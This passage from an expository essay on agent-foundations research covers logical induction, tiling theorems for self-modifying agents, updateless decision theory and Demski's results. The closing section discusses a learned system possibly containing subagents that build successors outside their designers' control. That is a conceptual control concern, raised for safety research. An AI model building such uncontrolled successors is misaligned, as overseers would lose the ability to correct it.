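The theory was also designed for uncertainty about mathematics and sets aside empirical uncertainty. This hardly matters in a fully known world such as the Game of Life, where predicting the state of a cell at step 500 is a mathematical problem because the state follows from the axioms. An agent that has to learn about its world through sensors can add a reading to its assumptions, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is still a logical inductor if the added sentence is consistent with T. The same holds for an endless list of sentences if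 a program can write the list out efficiently, but readings from an unknown world need not form such a list. Demski and colleagues nevertheless see a place for empirical uncertainty in the framework. The framework rules out losing bets that are both easy to describe and easy to compute, and they take ease of description to account roughly for uncertainty about the world.

### From later beliefs to later actions

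An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not want to leave a choice to its later self. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a strong swimmer who wants to reach another island. Once in the water, the agent could swim across or choose to sink and drown. It should obviously jump in and swim, but suppose it is not certain that it will act as planned. Let reaching the island be worth 10, staying 0 and drowning −100. With a 10% chance of choosing to sink, jumping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent stays where it is.

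The agent's fear is unfounded, but nothing corrects it. A trader could bet that the agent will swim if it jumps, but the agent never jumps, so the bet is never settled and the trader makes no profit. The self-trust theorem doesn't help either, because it concerns sentences that the inductor may later believe. The agent has no reason to expect its later self to learn anything more about a jump that never happens.

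Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for logical inductors, published in 2018. The agent chooses between two actions on every turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. The utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of choices fixes the utility to any desired accuracy. This rules out the button without a deadline, because however long the agent has waited, it could still press later. Continuity also means that late choices make very little difference to the utility, so the agent rescales it on each turn to keep the comparison between its two actions meaningful.

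The theorem states that, in the long run, the agent does not expect to gain by handing its next k choices to another efficient program, where k is a fixed number. The proof first shows that the agent prefers its own choice for one turn. Because the agent's present expectations match its expected future ones, this preference extends to two turns, then three, and so on up to k.

The main assumption is that the agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it would in fact choose. This can fail in a hostile environment that predicts the agent's action, penalises that action and rewards the other one. "Whatever I choose" is then worth 0, but if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either action, each particular action seems worth one half. The assumption must also hold when somebody has altered the agent's last few choices, so the agent needs accurate expectations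 about situations it would not have got itself into.

Two further restrictions leave the result far from the original aim. First, the other program must choose its actions without consulting the inductor's prices, so that the inductor can work out in advance what the program will do. The agent therefore prefers itself only to programs it can predict in detail, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust without such predictions. Second, k cannot grow with time, because small doubts about each turn accumulate. If the island drifted further away every day, the agent might never trust itself to finish the swim.

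The utility function also assigns a value to every possible sequence of actions, as if the designer had already worked out what each action would cause. This lets the agent cross the troll bridge and take the ten-dollar bill, but it makes the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

An agent could avoid the swimmer's difficulty by planning a whole sequence of actions on the assumption that it will carry them out. Wyeth shows that this has a drawback. A robot might be cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If the robot assumes that it controls all its future actions, it will keep returning to those rooms with a plan to behave properly this time. Physical events can change what an embedded agent does, so it cannot assume complete control over its later actions.

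Wyeth's alternative is a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and plans one step at a time. Wyeth tried to prove that this agent does nearly as well as possible if it assigns probability close to 1 to the true combination of its environment and its own policy. The post now marks the theorem as broken. An agent can predict its own actions almost perfectly and still underestimate the value of the actions it does not take.

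### Approval by expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask instead whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever strictly prefer to modify itself. If it never does, its design tiles. The agent does not have to prove that every later action is acceptable, so it does not face the condition that blocked the parent A1.

Many designs fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself to become one that pays.

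Updateless decision theory removes this motive, because the agent judges each response by the probabilities it held before it observed anything. It has two main versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, which is a list of responses to all possible observations. UDT 1.0 waits for an observation o and chooses only the response to it:

the action a with the highest E(u | the agent responds to o with a)

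where u is utility and E still uses the original probabilities.

Tiling is almost immediate for UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues assume a fair environment, where utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether self-modification produced it. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way from the start. But the agent settles every later choice in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self to decide.

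UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open and can fail to coordinate them. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, though it is told which attempt it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2. It would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

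One could assume that such failures never occur, and Demski and colleagues show that UDT 1.0 then tiles. They find this unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five more detailed assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
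- **Fairness:** a self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to carry it out and then giving the same response anyway.
- **Faith in the best choice:** the agent expects at least as much from "whichever response belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was.
- **Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response it would choose to the other observation by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
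- **Knowledge of the procedure:** the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0.

Let m be a self-modification available at observation o, which makes the agent respond to another observation o′ with r. Let m* be the action of only pretending to carry out m. Write V for expected utility, and let a stand for any action at o that is not a self-modification. The proof compares these values:

1. V(m at o) = V(m* at o and r at o′), by fairness.
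2. This is at most the highest V(a at o and a′ at o′) for any pair of actions a and a′.
3. That is at most the highest V(a at o and "the response in the best pair" at o′), by faith in the best choice.
4. This equals the highest V(a at o and "the response I will choose" at o′), by coordination.
5. This equals the highest V(a at o), by knowledge of the procedure.

So m is no better than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a delivery robot might consider rewiring itself in the morning so that it will take the north road if it snows. That is worth the same as leaving its wiring alone and taking the north road in snow. If the robot expects to choose the best road later, it gains nothing by fixing the choice now. The proof is partly consistent with the Vingean principle, since the robot doesn't need to know in advance which road it will choose.

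Faith in the best choice largely fills the role that the soundness schema had for A1. It lets the agent infer how good its later self's choice will be from a description of how that self will choose. Löb's theorem does not make this assumption contradictory, but the agent still needs some basis for it. Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

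The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano et al.'s probabilistic logic could supply these, but its probabilities are uncomputable. Logical induction is computable, but it works poorly with updateless decision theory, which relies on the agent's initial probabilities. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then.

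Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses its later thinking unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias the agent does not know. The agent sees some practice tosses before the predictor makes the real one. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay whenever heads has a probability below 10/11. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues conjecture that adding some conditions to logical induction would produce similar behaviour for discoveries made by reasoning, and eventually lead to a better tiling theorem.

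### Learning how good one's choices are

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up that was online by June 2026, weakens the assumption of faith in the best choice. It lets the agent underestimate the value of its unknown later choice by up to some amount ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it now shows that no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action.

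The follow-up then uses learning to shrink the error. Its agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and tests hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended pair of responses and a predicted reward. Under the follow-up's assumptions, the agent's average loss from not choosing the best pair tends to zero. The agent can still keep making mistakes. For example, if it made one in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make seven in the first million rounds, and its average loss would still approach zero.

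Learning the rewards does not ensure coordination. The follow-up first assumes that the probability of each response does not depend on the other response, and that one response to the first observation is best whatever the agent does at the second. It also offers an alternative to both assumptions, in which the agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because the fairness assumption makes each one worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses.

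This requires the agent to learn from experience instead of foreseeing outcomes, which is more realistic where mistakes do little harm. The agent must try an action infinitely often to learn its value, so the method does not help the swimmer, who can drown only once. The follow-up acknowledges that an agent with only one decision to make cannot use this method. Its results also assume that the agent and its modified version share one set of probabilities, so a successor that forms its own beliefs would require a new argument.

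### A fixed top level

A designer might avoid the problem by not letting the agent rewrite all of itself. In an exchange with Demski about this research, one participant suggested fixing the top level of a learning algorithm and allowing only what it learns to change. The learned part could still become very capable. Since the top level would never have to approve its own replacement, it might be easier to argue that the system would keep its desirable properties.

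Demski first replied that the Löbian obstacle had become less central in any case. Demski had lost interest in the logical approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious. Demski also thought it better to establish safety properties of a whole system than to prove each action safe. Reasoning like Löb's might still matter for cooperation between agents.

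Demski was more pessimistic about the fixed top level itself. Unless someone understands the algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A proof about what the system would eventually converge to would not settle this, because convergence would take too long in any interesting case. The other participant answered that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would imply that its parts were too limited to start improving themselves.

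Both points seem right, and together they imply that a fixed top level removes the need for self-approval if the designer can show that nothing below it will build a successor outside that level's control. The designer must either predict a learned system's behaviour in enough detail to show this or find a more general reason to trust the system.
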